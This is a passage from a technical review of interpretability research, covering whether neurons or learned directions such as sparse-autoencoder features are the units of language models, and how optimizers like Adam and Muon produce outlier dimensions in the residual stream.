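On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Elhage and colleagues removed this loss by adding a normalisation step (LayerNorm) after SoLU. They then compared the neurons with those of standard models in a blinded test. Some of the researchers spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading text on which it was strongly active, and judged whether one rule could explain at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that passed rose from about 35% in standard models to about 60%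 in SoLU models. In the largest model, with 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%. A 16-layer model with the extra normalisation but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU was not responsible for the whole gain.

Elhage and colleagues suspected that the normalisation had restored performance by recovering features that SoLU had hidden. LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard size, so it can enlarge a widely spread pattern that SoLU has shrunk. The neurons would then look clean before this step because the spread-out features were small there. To check, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Its weak activations were unrelated to those words much more often after the normalisation than before it. The check was informal and not blinded, and it covered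 one neuron in detail.

They regarded the loss and recovery of performance as the first real, though circumstantial, evidence for superposition in language models. This evidence is suggestive, but normalisation can also help training in other ways, which is why they had originally tried it. They later became more pessimistic about the readability test because it looked only at strong activations. The toy networks show that a neuron shared by several features can appear to represent only one when it is most active.

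Bricken and colleagues took the architectural approach further, then abandoned it. They trained models with very sparse activations, in some cases with only one neuron active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several features. To see why, suppose there are four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at a time, and each calls for a different next token. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off.

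- If the neuron responds only to A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise has to guess among three tokens. Its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$.
- If the neuron responds to both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its average loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

Training favours the shared neuron because it gives the lower loss, even though one neuron can't be in superposition with anything. Bricken and colleagues concluded that changing the architecture would not produce language models in which every neuron has one meaning. But the example doesn't favour learned directions either, because the neuron has the same value for A as for B, so no later analysis of its activations could separate the two.

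### Comparing learned features with neurons

Bricken and colleagues instead looked for features after training the model. They chose a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLU neurons, which they described as the simplest language model that nobody deeply understands, and trained SAEs on the neurons' values. Although these values already have a privileged basis, the researchers expected the layer to represent many more than 512 features, in which case no set of 512 axes could give each feature its own.

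The SAE approximates the vector of neuron values $h$ as

$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i(h)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(h) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i \cdot (h - b) + c_i\big).$$

Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, and $f_i$ is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training reduces the squared error of the approximation while penalising the sum of the strengths, so that few features are active at a time. A $d_i$ can point along a single neuron, so the method could have returned neurons if they had been the best solution. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 features in most detail.

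One of the features that Bricken and colleagues found responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Setting the feature to zero makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text. No neuron does anything similar. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The feature's direction has sizeable coefficients on 27 neurons, and someone who studied only neurons would effectively miss it. Bricken and colleagues found the same for features that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). The neuron closest to the base64 feature had a correlation of only 0.18 with it.

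They had picked these features because they were easy to check, so they also tested the dictionary more broadly. One researcher scored 162 features and neurons for how well an explanation fitted, without knowing which were neurons. This time the examples came from the whole range of activation strengths, to avoid the weakness of the SoLU test. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the researcher couldn't form a hypothesis. In an automated test, Anthropic's language model Claude used an explanation of each unit to predict which tokens the unit would make more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

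This is strong evidence that learned directions can be easier to read than the neurons of the same layer. It is weaker evidence that they are the model's real units, for several reasons:

- The dictionary had eight times as many units as the layer had neurons, so each could have a narrower role.
- Replacing the neuron values with the SAE's approximation kept 79% of the MLP's contribution to prediction. The largest dictionary kept 94.5%, but with 256 features for every neuron.
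- Good scores need not mean that training has found the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite later experiments in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard tests.

As a control, Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on the transformer with its weights shuffled. They found many features for single tokens but few others they could interpret, so the trained model contributed structure that the text alone did not. They remained agnostic about whether models are fundamentally made of features or features are just a convenient description. Arora and colleagues base much of their case for neurons on a different test from readability, which is whether a small circuit can account for a behaviour.

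### Groups of neurons and parts of neurons

More recent methods don't treat the choice as one between single neurons and unrestricted directions. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, look for small groups of neurons that are active together. They collect the neuron values for many tokens in a matrix $A$, with one column per token, and approximate it as

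$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \ge 0.$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, a weighted combination of neurons, and $Y$ records how strongly each feature is present in each token. The entries of $Y$ can't be negative, so features can be added but not subtracted, which favors features that are parts of a whole. After each step, the method keeps only the largest weights in each column of $Z$, so every feature involves few neurons.

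This restriction makes sense only in a privileged basis, because without one, the number of coordinates a feature uses would be arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues had already named this middle case in 2022, calling a representation partially basis-aligned if each feature uses only a few neurons.

Shafran and colleagues tested whether amplifying a feature steers a model's text towards the matching concept without making the text incoherent. Their features did better than SAE features in every layer tested in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, and often matched or beat directions computed from labelled examples of the concept. Their features were about as good as publicly available SAEs at detecting concepts.

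In GPT-2, the features for the seven days of the week shared a core group of neurons, and each day also had some neurons of its own. Amplifying the core group in GPT-2 Large raised the scores of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons specific to Thursday raised the score of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered the scores of most other days. The concept of each day therefore seems to involve a group of neurons, some of which also help to represent the other days.

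These comparisons have limitations. The public SAEs were trained on the MLP's output $m$, not on neuron values, and Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that the SAEs they trained on neuron values might do better with more tuning. They also tested at most 400 features at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, describes this family of methods as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations but says systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

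Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, instead divide a single neuron into parts. Their method, ROTATE, needs no text. It starts from one of a neuron's weight vectors $w$ and uses the model's final matrix to score every token in the vocabulary. If a vector has a clear meaning, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be close to average, which gives the scores a high kurtosis. To check this, Avrahamy and colleagues used neurons that earlier work had linked to single concepts. The typical such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of randomly chosen neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in another.

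ROTATE then searches for a rotated vector $v$ that has a higher kurtosis but stays close to $w$, by minimising

$$-\lambda \log\big(1 + \mathrm{Kurt}(v)\big) + 1 - \cos(v, w),$$

where $\mathrm{Kurt}(v)$ is the kurtosis of $v$'s token scores. It records $v$ as one "vocabulary channel", masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and repeats the search, 50 times in the main experiments. The result is a list of concepts that together make up most of the neuron's weight vector.

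Avrahamy and colleagues compared the channels with SAE features that pointed in similar directions to the neuron's weights. They asked a language model to write sentences that matched each description and sentences that didn't. Depending on the layer, the matching sentences activated the neuron more than the others did for 46–71% of the channels, compared with 33–49% of the SAE features. A language model also matched 49–60% of a neuron's strongest inputs to the right channel out of five, compared with 36–49% for SAE features. The SAEs were at a disadvantage because they were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to divide up neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues also chose layers in which weights relate closely to the vocabulary.

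They then removed individual channels from the weights. Removing the channel that best matched an input brought the neuron's activation on that input close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. This is partly a result of the set-up, because they had assigned each input to the channel most aligned with it. On the output side, removing a channel cut the frequency of its tokens by 87–90% when they decoded the weight vector into text. But an active neuron writes all its output channels to the stream at once, in fixed proportions. The channels describe the neuron's contents in finer detail, but the model can't use that neuron to write one of them without the others.

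### Conditions under which neurons must align

None of these experiments tells us in advance which networks will have aligned neurons. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, prove a theorem about this. They suppose that a set of hidden variables generates the data and that a network learns to classify the data. They prove that each neuron will represent exactly one variable if the following conditions hold:

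- There are exactly as many neurons as variables, and the classes differ in enough ways to reveal all the variables.
- The class comes first and determines how the variables are distributed. All classes are equally common. Within a class, the variables are independent and never negative, and each follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare. The overall uncertainty about the variables is the same in every class.
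- The neurons' values are never negative, and their total variance within classes has a fixed average.
- Training finds the best possible classifier and, among equally good ones, the one whose activations have the smallest average square.

Under these conditions, every neuron in an optimal classifier is a weighted sum of the variables, with no negative weights. The last condition then rules out mixtures. For example, if two independent variables each have mean 1 and variance 1, a neuron equal to the first variable has an average square of $1 + 1^2 = 2$. A neuron equal to their sum divided by $\sqrt2$ also has variance 1, but its mean is $\sqrt2$, so its average square is $1 + 2 = 3$. Mixing makes the activations larger without improving the classifier. If negative values were allowed, a neuron equal to the difference of the variables divided by $\sqrt2$ would have mean 0 and an average square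 of 1, which is smaller than the aligned neuron's.

Experiments on artificial data agreed with the theorem. Networks with a ReLU output and exponential variables gradually developed aligned neurons, while networks without the ReLU kept mixtures. Moderate departures from equal uncertainty or from the exponential shape had little effect on the alignment, but allowing negative variables weakened it substantially.

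Zhou and Klindt prove that when a network has fewer neurons than the classification task requires, the best network generally distorts the variables so that one can't recover them even as linear mixtures. They also say that learned directions should succeed when the labels depend on many rarely active variables only through a smaller set of linear combinations. A network can then learn those combinations, and under a further condition on them, a sparse method can recover the original variables. In their tests without labelled variables, the recovered and true variables had a correlation of about 0.86 when one variable was active at a time, and less when more were active.

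Language models fit the conditions for alignment poorly. SwiGLU neurons often take negative values, and most MLP neurons feed into further layers rather than a final classifier. The theorem also assumes that there are enough neurons for every variable, but a model that uses superposition has fewer neurons than variables.

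## Outlier dimensions in the residual stream and the part played by the Adam optimizer

The residual stream is a useful comparison for MLP neurons because the surrounding matrices can absorb any rotation of it, so the architecture does not privilege its coordinates. If only the architecture mattered, features would lie along arbitrary directions. A large feature would add roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its size to each of the $d$ coordinates, and no coordinate would stand out.

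In practice, a few coordinates of the residual stream do stand out. Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, studied them because they interfere with quantisation, which saves memory by storing each number in fewer bits. Eight bits allow only about 250 values, so a single huge number makes the steps between them coarse, and many small numbers round to zero. Some coordinates, now known as outlier dimensions, had values up to 20 times larger than the others. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a sequence of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlying values, all in the same six coordinates.

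Dettmers and colleagues found the same pattern in models from three software frameworks, so a bug is unlikely to explain it. Setting the outlier dimensions to zero raised perplexity by 600–1,000%, while zeroing seven random dimensions raised it by about 0.1%. Randomly oriented features would be unlikely to keep aligning with the axes like this, so something other than the basic architecture must distinguish the axes.

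### The kurtosis test

Counting outliers requires a threshold for what counts as large. In their 2023 paper on the residual stream, Elhage and colleagues proposed a test that needs no threshold. It treats the coordinates of one token's stream vector as a sample of numbers and computes their kurtosis,

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (x_j - \mu)^2\right)^2},$$

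where $\mu$ is the average coordinate. The test then averages the result over many tokens.

If the axes are arbitrary, the kurtosis of a stream vector's coordinates should be about 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. A random direction can be chosen by drawing each coordinate independently from a Gaussian and rescaling the result. A stream vector made of randomly oriented features is a sum of such vectors, and sums of independent Gaussian numbers are also Gaussian.

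For example, suppose a vector has 1,280 coordinates, the width of the model in the 2023 paper, and that 1,279 of them come from a standard Gaussian while the last one is 20. The average square is about $(1{,}279 + 400)/1{,}280 \approx 1.31$, and the average fourth power is about $(3 \times 1{,}279 + 160{,}000)/1{,}280 \approx 128$. The kurtosis is about $128/1.31^2 \approx 74$, and nearly 98% of the fourth-power total comes from the last coordinate.

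Randomly rotating the vector spreads the outlier across all the coordinates, adding about $20/\sqrt{1{,}280} \approx 0.56$ to a typical one. This is hard to notice among values that already vary by about 1, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. The vector still has a component of 20 in one particular direction, but the test detects large values only if they line up with the axes.

A kurtosis well above 3 is therefore good evidence that the axes are not arbitrary. A kurtosis of 3 is weaker evidence that they are arbitrary because, as Elhage and colleagues note, it could also occur if feature strengths were themselves Gaussian.

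### Rotations before and during training

Elhage and colleagues trained a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates had a value above 6 somewhere in a test batch of about 131,000 tokens. The kurtosis was far above 3, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same vectors. They then looked for the cause by ruling out possible explanations.

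LayerNorm was a plausible cause of the outliers because it depends on the axes. A version with a single scale worked just as well, but the tails of the activation distribution were about as heavy as before, or slightly heavier. LayerNorm's dependence on the axes was therefore not necessary for the outliers.

Rounding was another possible cause of the outlier dimensions. Computers store a limited number of digits, so adding a tiny number to a huge one loses information. A network might therefore do better if it kept large and small features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model barely changed its loss, so the finished model did not depend on such an arrangement. Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training.

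To test this, they trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in:

- In the shared-rotation model, every layer's output passed through the same rotation on its way into the stream, and every layer's input passed through the reverse rotation. All the layers worked in one set of axes, but the stream used another.
- In the independent-rotations model, every input and output had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

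Neither change limits what the model can compute, because an adjacent matrix can absorb a rotation. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the ordinary model and had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3 in the residual stream.

In the shared-rotation model, however, the outliers had only moved to a different basis. When Elhage and colleagues measured the vectors after the reverse rotation, just before the MLP's up-projection, the tails were about as heavy as in the ordinary model. So the outliers lined up with the axes in which the model stores its weights. This is strong evidence against rounding as the cause, since rounding would favor the axes of the stream, where the model adds large and small numbers together.

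The independent-rotations model had only slight tails at the same point, mostly in early layers. One layer alone seems to produce very little alignment, and the large outliers appear when many layers share the same axes.

The equal losses also show that the model can perform well without the alignment. The Adam optimizer was the most likely remaining cause, but Elhage and colleagues did not claim to have proved that it was responsible.

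### Why Adam depends on the axes

An optimizer is the rule that changes the weights during training. It uses the gradient $g$, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes the step $-\eta g$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square, separately for each weight:

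$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)\,g^2, \qquad \text{step} = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v} + \varepsilon}.$$

The squares and division act entry by entry, so weights with small gradients take larger steps relative to their gradients than weights with large gradients do. The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and the small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero.

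Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 4)$, the same arrow as in the earlier example of turned axes. SGD takes the step $-\eta(3, 4)$. If the axes are turned so that the gradient becomes $(5, 0)$, SGD takes the step $-\eta(5, 0)$, which is the same movement in the new coordinates.

Adam's first step divides each entry of the gradient by its own size. The resulting update is $-\eta(1, 1)$ if we compute it in the original axes. If we compute it in the turned axes, it is $-\eta(1, 0)$, which equals $-\eta(0.6, 0.8)$ in the original axes. The update to the same model therefore depends on the axes used to describe it, and the difference can grow with every step.

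Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, traces Adam's dependence on the basis to its squaring of gradient entries. Squaring the entries and then rotating them generally gives a different result from rotating first. Only reordering the entries or flipping their signs avoids this problem. Elementwise nonlinearities allow nearly the same changes of axes, so Adam breaks rotational symmetry in much the same way, but in every weight matrix.

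Singh also trained pairs of small transformers to do modular addition. In an attention layer, the attention scores depend on the query and key weight matrices only through their product, so rotating both matrices together leaves the scores unchanged. The two models in each pair started with the same function but differed by such a rotation, and they trained on the same data in the same order. With SGD, they stayed as close as two copies that differed only by a tiny perturbation. With Adam, they separated at the first step, and the products of their query and key weights ended up 56% apart.

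Adam's axes can therefore affect which solution a model learns, as well as how its internal numbers are arranged. But this experiment did not measure outliers, so it doesn't show that Adam causes them.

### Changing the optimizer

A more direct approach is to train the same model with different optimizers. In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD with momentum, which averages gradients over time without rescaling each weight's update. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

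Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, ran a similar comparison on a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters:

| Optimizer | Perplexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 26.6 | 140 |
| RMSProp | 27.4 | 70.5 |
| SGD with momentum | 25.3 | 5.0 |
| SGD without momentum | 33.4 | 3.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 26.8 | 3.0 |

Like Adam, RMSProp rescales each weight's step, but it does not average the gradient itself. The SGD models trained for eight times as long as the others, so those two rows differ in more than the optimizer.

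Kaul and colleagues designed OrthoAdam, which allows a cleaner comparison. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random rotation $Q$, computes Adam's step in the rotated axes, and uses $Q^{\top}$ to rotate the step back. This keeps Adam's rescaling and most of its speed, but the rescaling is no longer along the model's own axes. The outliers disappeared with almost no change in perplexity. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a change to attention together reduced the kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 for tokens after the first, and perplexity went from 13.4 to 13.3.

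Ordinary attention weights must add up to 1, so an attention head has to attend to something even when no token is relevant, and it often attends to the first token. Kaul and colleagues added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, which lets the weights add up to less than 1. Every model in the table had this change and a normalisation step with a single scale.

Reversing either change brought the outliers back, even with OrthoAdam. The kurtosis was 323 with the ordinary softmax, 188 with LayerNorm, and 381 with a version of RMSNorm that has a separate scale for each coordinate. In a Llama 2 model of similar size that kept the ordinary softmax, switching from Adam to OrthoAdam left the kurtosis of later tokens at about 170. Kaul and colleagues call adaptive optimizers the primary cause of outliers, but their results support the weaker conclusion that both Adam and parts of the model can cause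 them.

The 2023 LayerNorm experiment showed that outliers can appear without a separate scale for each coordinate, but it did not show that such scales are harmless.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, had reached a similar view. They used SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated axes derived from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model with ordinary LayerNorm, SOAP reduced their version of kurtosis, whose minimum is 1, from 61 to 5 and improved perplexity from 15.4 to 14.8. With Adam itself, lower learning rates and a larger $\varepsilon$ each reduced the outliers. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the scaling of each weight's steps depend less on that weight's own gradients.

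He et al. also reduced outliers without changing the optimizer, by redesigning the transformer block to remove its usual normalisation layers. In a 7-billion-parameter model, peak kurtosis was then below 10, compared with over 600 in the standard design, and the loss was about the same. They suggest that the extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and optimizers that rescale each weight's update separately.

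An identity they derive helps to explain how both can matter. Let $X$ be a matrix of stream vectors with one row for each of $n$ tokens and one column for each of $d$ coordinates, scaled so that the average squared entry is 1. Then

$$n^2 d\,\mathrm{Kurt}(X) + \sum_{i \neq j}(X^{\top}X)_{ij}^2 = \sum_{a,b}(XX^{\top})_{ab}^2.$$

The right side is large when the vectors of different tokens are similar, and it doesn't change if we rotate the stream. The left side splits the same total between outlying coordinates and correlations between coordinates. If all tokens share a large component, it can appear either as one huge coordinate or as many smaller, correlated ones. So the architecture and the data could create a large shared component, while the optimizer influences whether that component lines up with an axis. This is an interpretation rather than a theorem about training, but He and colleagues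 found that in an Adam-trained model, the layers with the highest kurtosis tended to be those where different tokens had the most similar vectors.

### Evidence from Muon

*Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026) lists Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4 among the large language models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer than Adam. Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. If the running average of the gradient is $U\Sigma V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ contain perpendicular directions and $\Sigma$ contains their sizes, Muon steps in the direction $UV^{\top}$. Rotating the gradients by $R$ changes the average to $U\Sigma V^{\top}R$ and the step to $UV^{\top}R$, which is the same step in the new axes, so Muon doesn't favour any axes.

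In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that switching from Adam to Muon doesn't remove outliers, which suggests that Adam isn't their only cause. In models with 1.4 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, excess kurtosis was 1,819 with Adam and 1,575 with Muon.

*Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) notes that developers who use Muon typically still use Adam for parameters such as the embeddings, which may be part of the explanation. But when Park and colleagues trained a model that used Muon for the embeddings too, its excess kurtosis was still 361.

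They then tried two further changes, using a normalisation step with a single scale and adding a matrix that mixes the coordinates of the embeddings. Excess kurtosis was 67 with one change alone and 703 with the other, but fell to 0.04 with both. The average score on ten benchmarks was then 41.4, about the same as the 41.5 for Adam. No outliers appeared when they trained this version on a trillion tokens either. Getting rid of the outliers therefore required removing several sources of axis-dependence at once.

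The optimizer seems to matter less in fine-tuning than in initial training. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compared fine-tuning with Adam and Muon on eight tasks. Activation kurtosis was lower with Muon on four, slightly higher on two and about equal on the other two. We therefore can't assume that a model's residual stream coordinates are interchangeable just because part of its training used Muon.

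### What outlier dimensions do

A model may use an outlier dimension even if the optimizer helped to create it. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied the last layer of eight models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They called a coordinate an outlier dimension if its typical value over 50,000 Wikipedia passages was among the most extreme 1% of all values in the layer. Each model had 4 to 38 outlier dimensions among several thousand coordinates.

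Outlier dimensions differ from massive activations, which are even larger but occur only at particular tokens, such as the first token or punctuation marks. Many experiments that measure kurtosis pick up both. The changed softmax in the OrthoAdam experiments, for example, mainly affected the first token.

When Macocco and colleagues set the 36 outlier dimensions in Pythia-12B to zero, the accuracy of next-token prediction fell from 43.0% to 34.3%. Removing the same number of random coordinates made almost no difference. When they kept the outlier dimensions and set everything else to zero, the model predicted only 195 different tokens instead of about 7,500, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages.

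The outlier dimensions therefore push the model towards common words, which are reasonable guesses when nothing else is known. They do this even when a common word would be wrong. When Pythia-12B correctly leans towards "States", the outlier dimensions still favour "the" about as strongly as usual, but the other 5,084 coordinates together favour "States" by a larger margin. Macocco and colleagues compare the outlier dimensions to a constant term that the rest of the model has to counteract when a rarer word fits the context.

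Five of the eight models showed this pattern. In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, removing the outlier dimensions barely affected accuracy. In Stable-12B, removing them reduced accuracy, but the dimensions didn't clearly favour common words.

Some of the large values come from the last MLP layer. Macocco and colleagues decomposed that layer's down-projection in Pythia-12B into its main output directions. One of the strongest directions had 43 unusually large entries, 25 of them in outlier dimensions. The final LayerNorm's scales and biases also tended to be large in the outlier dimensions.

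Pythia-12B learned to favour common words before it used outlier dimensions to do so. After 500 training steps, it already predicted common words too often but had only one outlier dimension. Many more appeared after about 3,000 steps, and removing them had a substantial effect only later.

### Broken symmetry and units of computation

Setting outlier dimensions to zero can ruin a model, yet models without outliers perform just as well. These findings are compatible because the same information can be positioned differently on the axes. A rotation changes that position and preserves the information, whereas setting a coordinate to zero destroys whatever it contained.

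*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes massive activations as implicit biases in attention. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models given a separate, protected channel for their answers rebuilt the same kind of outlier inside it, which suggests that the outliers have a function. But the outlier-free models of Park and colleagues still had attention heads that concentrated on the first token, even though the relevant values were spread over many coordinates rather than aligned with a few extreme ones.

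The same reasoning applies to the dimensions that favour common words. Their effect on a token's score is a sum of products, $\sum_j x_j w_j$, where $x_j$ is the value of an outlier dimension and $w_j$ is the token's weight for it. Rotating the stream preserves this sum if we also rotate the token's weights. Since the values of the outlier dimensions change little with context, their joint effect is close to that of one fixed vector. That vector would be a more natural explanation of the effect than 36 separate coordinates.

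Heavy tails along an axis are therefore evidence that training broke a symmetry, and they can help us find something the model uses. But at least in this case, evidence that an axis is privileged doesn't show that it is a unit of computation. Whether ordinary residual stream coordinates carry recognisable content is a separate question.

This doesn't refute the case for neurons, because their basis is privileged for a different reason. With suitable changes to training, a model can do without special axes in the residual stream, but no choice of optimizer makes it possible to rotate neurons through a ReLU without changing the function. However, the kurtosis test is of little use for neurons, because the nonlinearity produces heavy tails by itself. Applying ReLU to samples from a standard Gaussian raises their kurtosis from 3 to about 5.4 without any learning.

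The optimizer also complicates the evidence that features align with neurons. Adam rescales the gradient of every entry in the up-projection and down-projection, so it favours the neuron axes as well as the stream axes. Optimizers can also affect what MLPs learn. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) traces most of Muon's faster learning to the MLP blocks and two of the attention matrices, and finds that Muon learns rare facts more effectively than Adam. If the neurons of an Adam-trained model look unusually meaningful, Adam could be part of the reason.

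Adam is unlikely to be the only reason features line up with neurons. In Bird's experiments, activations clustered along the directions on which the activation function acted, even when those directions were not neuron axes. Nothing in Adam would favour those directions, so the nonlinearity must also have had an effect. But those networks were tiny, and the larger optimizer comparisons measured outliers in the residual stream, not how well features lined up with neurons. We therefore still don't know how much of that alignment in a language model comes from the nonlinearity and how much from Adam.

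## Whether individual coordinates recur across separately trained models

Outlier dimensions are a handful of coordinates among thousands, and they reveal little about the rest. Researchers can study the rest by comparing models trained from different random initial weights. If the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary, two models could learn the same information, but each would store it in a different random rotation. A coordinate in one model would then match a coordinate in the other no better than a random direction would. If individual coordinates match better than that, something must have pushed both models towards similar axes.

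Suppose two models each have one coordinate that measures a sentence's length and another that measures its formality, and that these properties are independent. Each coordinate then has a correlation of 1 with its counterpart in the other model. If we rotate the first model's axes by 45 degrees, each new coordinate mixes the two properties equally, and its correlation with either coordinate of the second model is 0.71. If the second model's axes had been arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference on average.

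This test measures whether coordinates recur, and it requires no view about what they mean. Checking whether a coordinate has recognisable content requires comparing it with something outside the model, such as a grammatical property. A coordinate could track an odd mixture of topics in every model, or formality in only one. As de Varda and colleagues point out, polysemy doesn't settle either question, because a coordinate that responds to many things can still favour one of them more than a random direction would.

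### Rotating one vision network against another

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, ran a test of this kind on image networks. They first needed to score how well individual units match between networks with different numbers of units. Averaging each unit's correlation with its best match in the other network favours large networks. Suppose network X has three units, network Y has three units uncorrelated with those of X, and network Z has copies of all six. X and Y would each match Z perfectly, even though their units are uncorrelated with each other.

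Soft matching avoids this by making every unit in both networks count equally. If $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of the other, the score is

$$s = \max_P \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}, \qquad P_{ij} \ge 0, \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_x}, \quad \sum_i P_{ij} = \frac{1}{N_y},$$

where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of units. X now scores only 0.5 against Z, because half of Z's units have no good partner in X. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing.

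Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one network's axes to a random orientation. The score fell as the rotation increased, in both early and late layers. This held for networks that differed only in their starting weights, for networks with different designs (ResNet20 and VGG16), and for networks trained on different sets of images. Khosla and Williams suggest that the ReLU is responsible, since it acts along particular axes. The result is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that trained networks do not share a unique basis, because axes can agree better than chance and still differ a great deal. It is evidence that axes recur, but it does not show that they are interpretable, and Khosla and Williams note that most hidden units in such networks have no obvious meaning.

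### The residual streams of twelve language models

In November 2026, de Varda and colleagues published a similar test of the residual stream, where no elementwise nonlinearity acts on the coordinates. They used twelve language models from six families, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Three were Mamba models, which process text without attention. They ran 627 sentences through each model and averaged the residual stream vector over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special token, because these tokens often had very large activations that inflated the results.

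Every coordinate then had a profile of 627 numbers, one per sentence. To compare a source model with a target, they followed these steps:

1. On 60% of the sentences, they found the source coordinate that correlated most strongly with each target coordinate, whether positively or negatively.
2. They measured the correlations of the same pairs on sentences they had held out, and averaged them. Without this step, choosing the best of hundreds of coordinates would reward chance matches.
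3. They rotated the source's axes gradually towards a random position and repeated the matching, using ten random rotations.
4. They used gradient descent to search for the rotation that gave the best matches.

This score lets several target coordinates share a partner, a weakness that soft matching avoids. But rotation doesn't change the number of coordinates, so this weakness can't explain a drop in the score after rotation.

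One study compared Pythia-160M with twelve other models, including a copy trained from a different random seed. The correlation between a target coordinate and its best match averaged 0.27 in the native axes (those the model came with) and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) was positive for all twelve pairs. The copy matched best, at 0.30, but rotation lowered its score by about as much as the others. The best-matching native coordinate explains roughly 7% of the variance in a typical target coordinate, and the best-matching rotated one explains about 6%.

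De Varda and colleagues also replaced the target model with other things. One was the brain activity of people reading the same sentences, measured by fMRI in small volumes of tissue called voxels. The others were properties that people can name, which makes them tests of content:

| Target | Correlation lost after a random rotation | Models with a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Brain responses, 384 sentences | 0.011 (from 0.065 to 0.054) | 12 of 12 |
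| Brain responses, 243 sentences | 0.019 (from 0.071 to 0.052) | 12 of 12 |
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 |
| Correct categories ("caterpillars, and other insects") | 0.046 | 10 of 12 |
| Ratings of words on six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 |
| Ratings of words on emotion | 0.032 | 9 of 12 |

The losses for the brain responses are about 17% and 27%. The correlations are tiny partly because the recordings are noisy. Even in the most reliable fifth of the voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of 0.09 in one experiment and 0.13 in the other. The second brain result is somewhat fragile, since it became marginal when the matching allowed only positive correlations. De Varda and colleagues attribute this change to an oddity of the largest GPT-2 model.

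The consistency across models is good evidence that the native axes are not arbitrary. But the average difference is only 0.021, which is weak evidence about any one coordinate. All coordinates might recur slightly, or a few might recur strongly and the rest not at all.

Outlier dimensions could account for some of the difference. A random rotation spreads their variation over all the new coordinates, which makes the coordinates more alike and good matches harder to find. De Varda and colleagues standardise the coordinates, but this prevents the problem only if they do it before the rotation. Repeating the test on models trained without outlier dimensions would be a cleaner check.

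### Partially canonical axes

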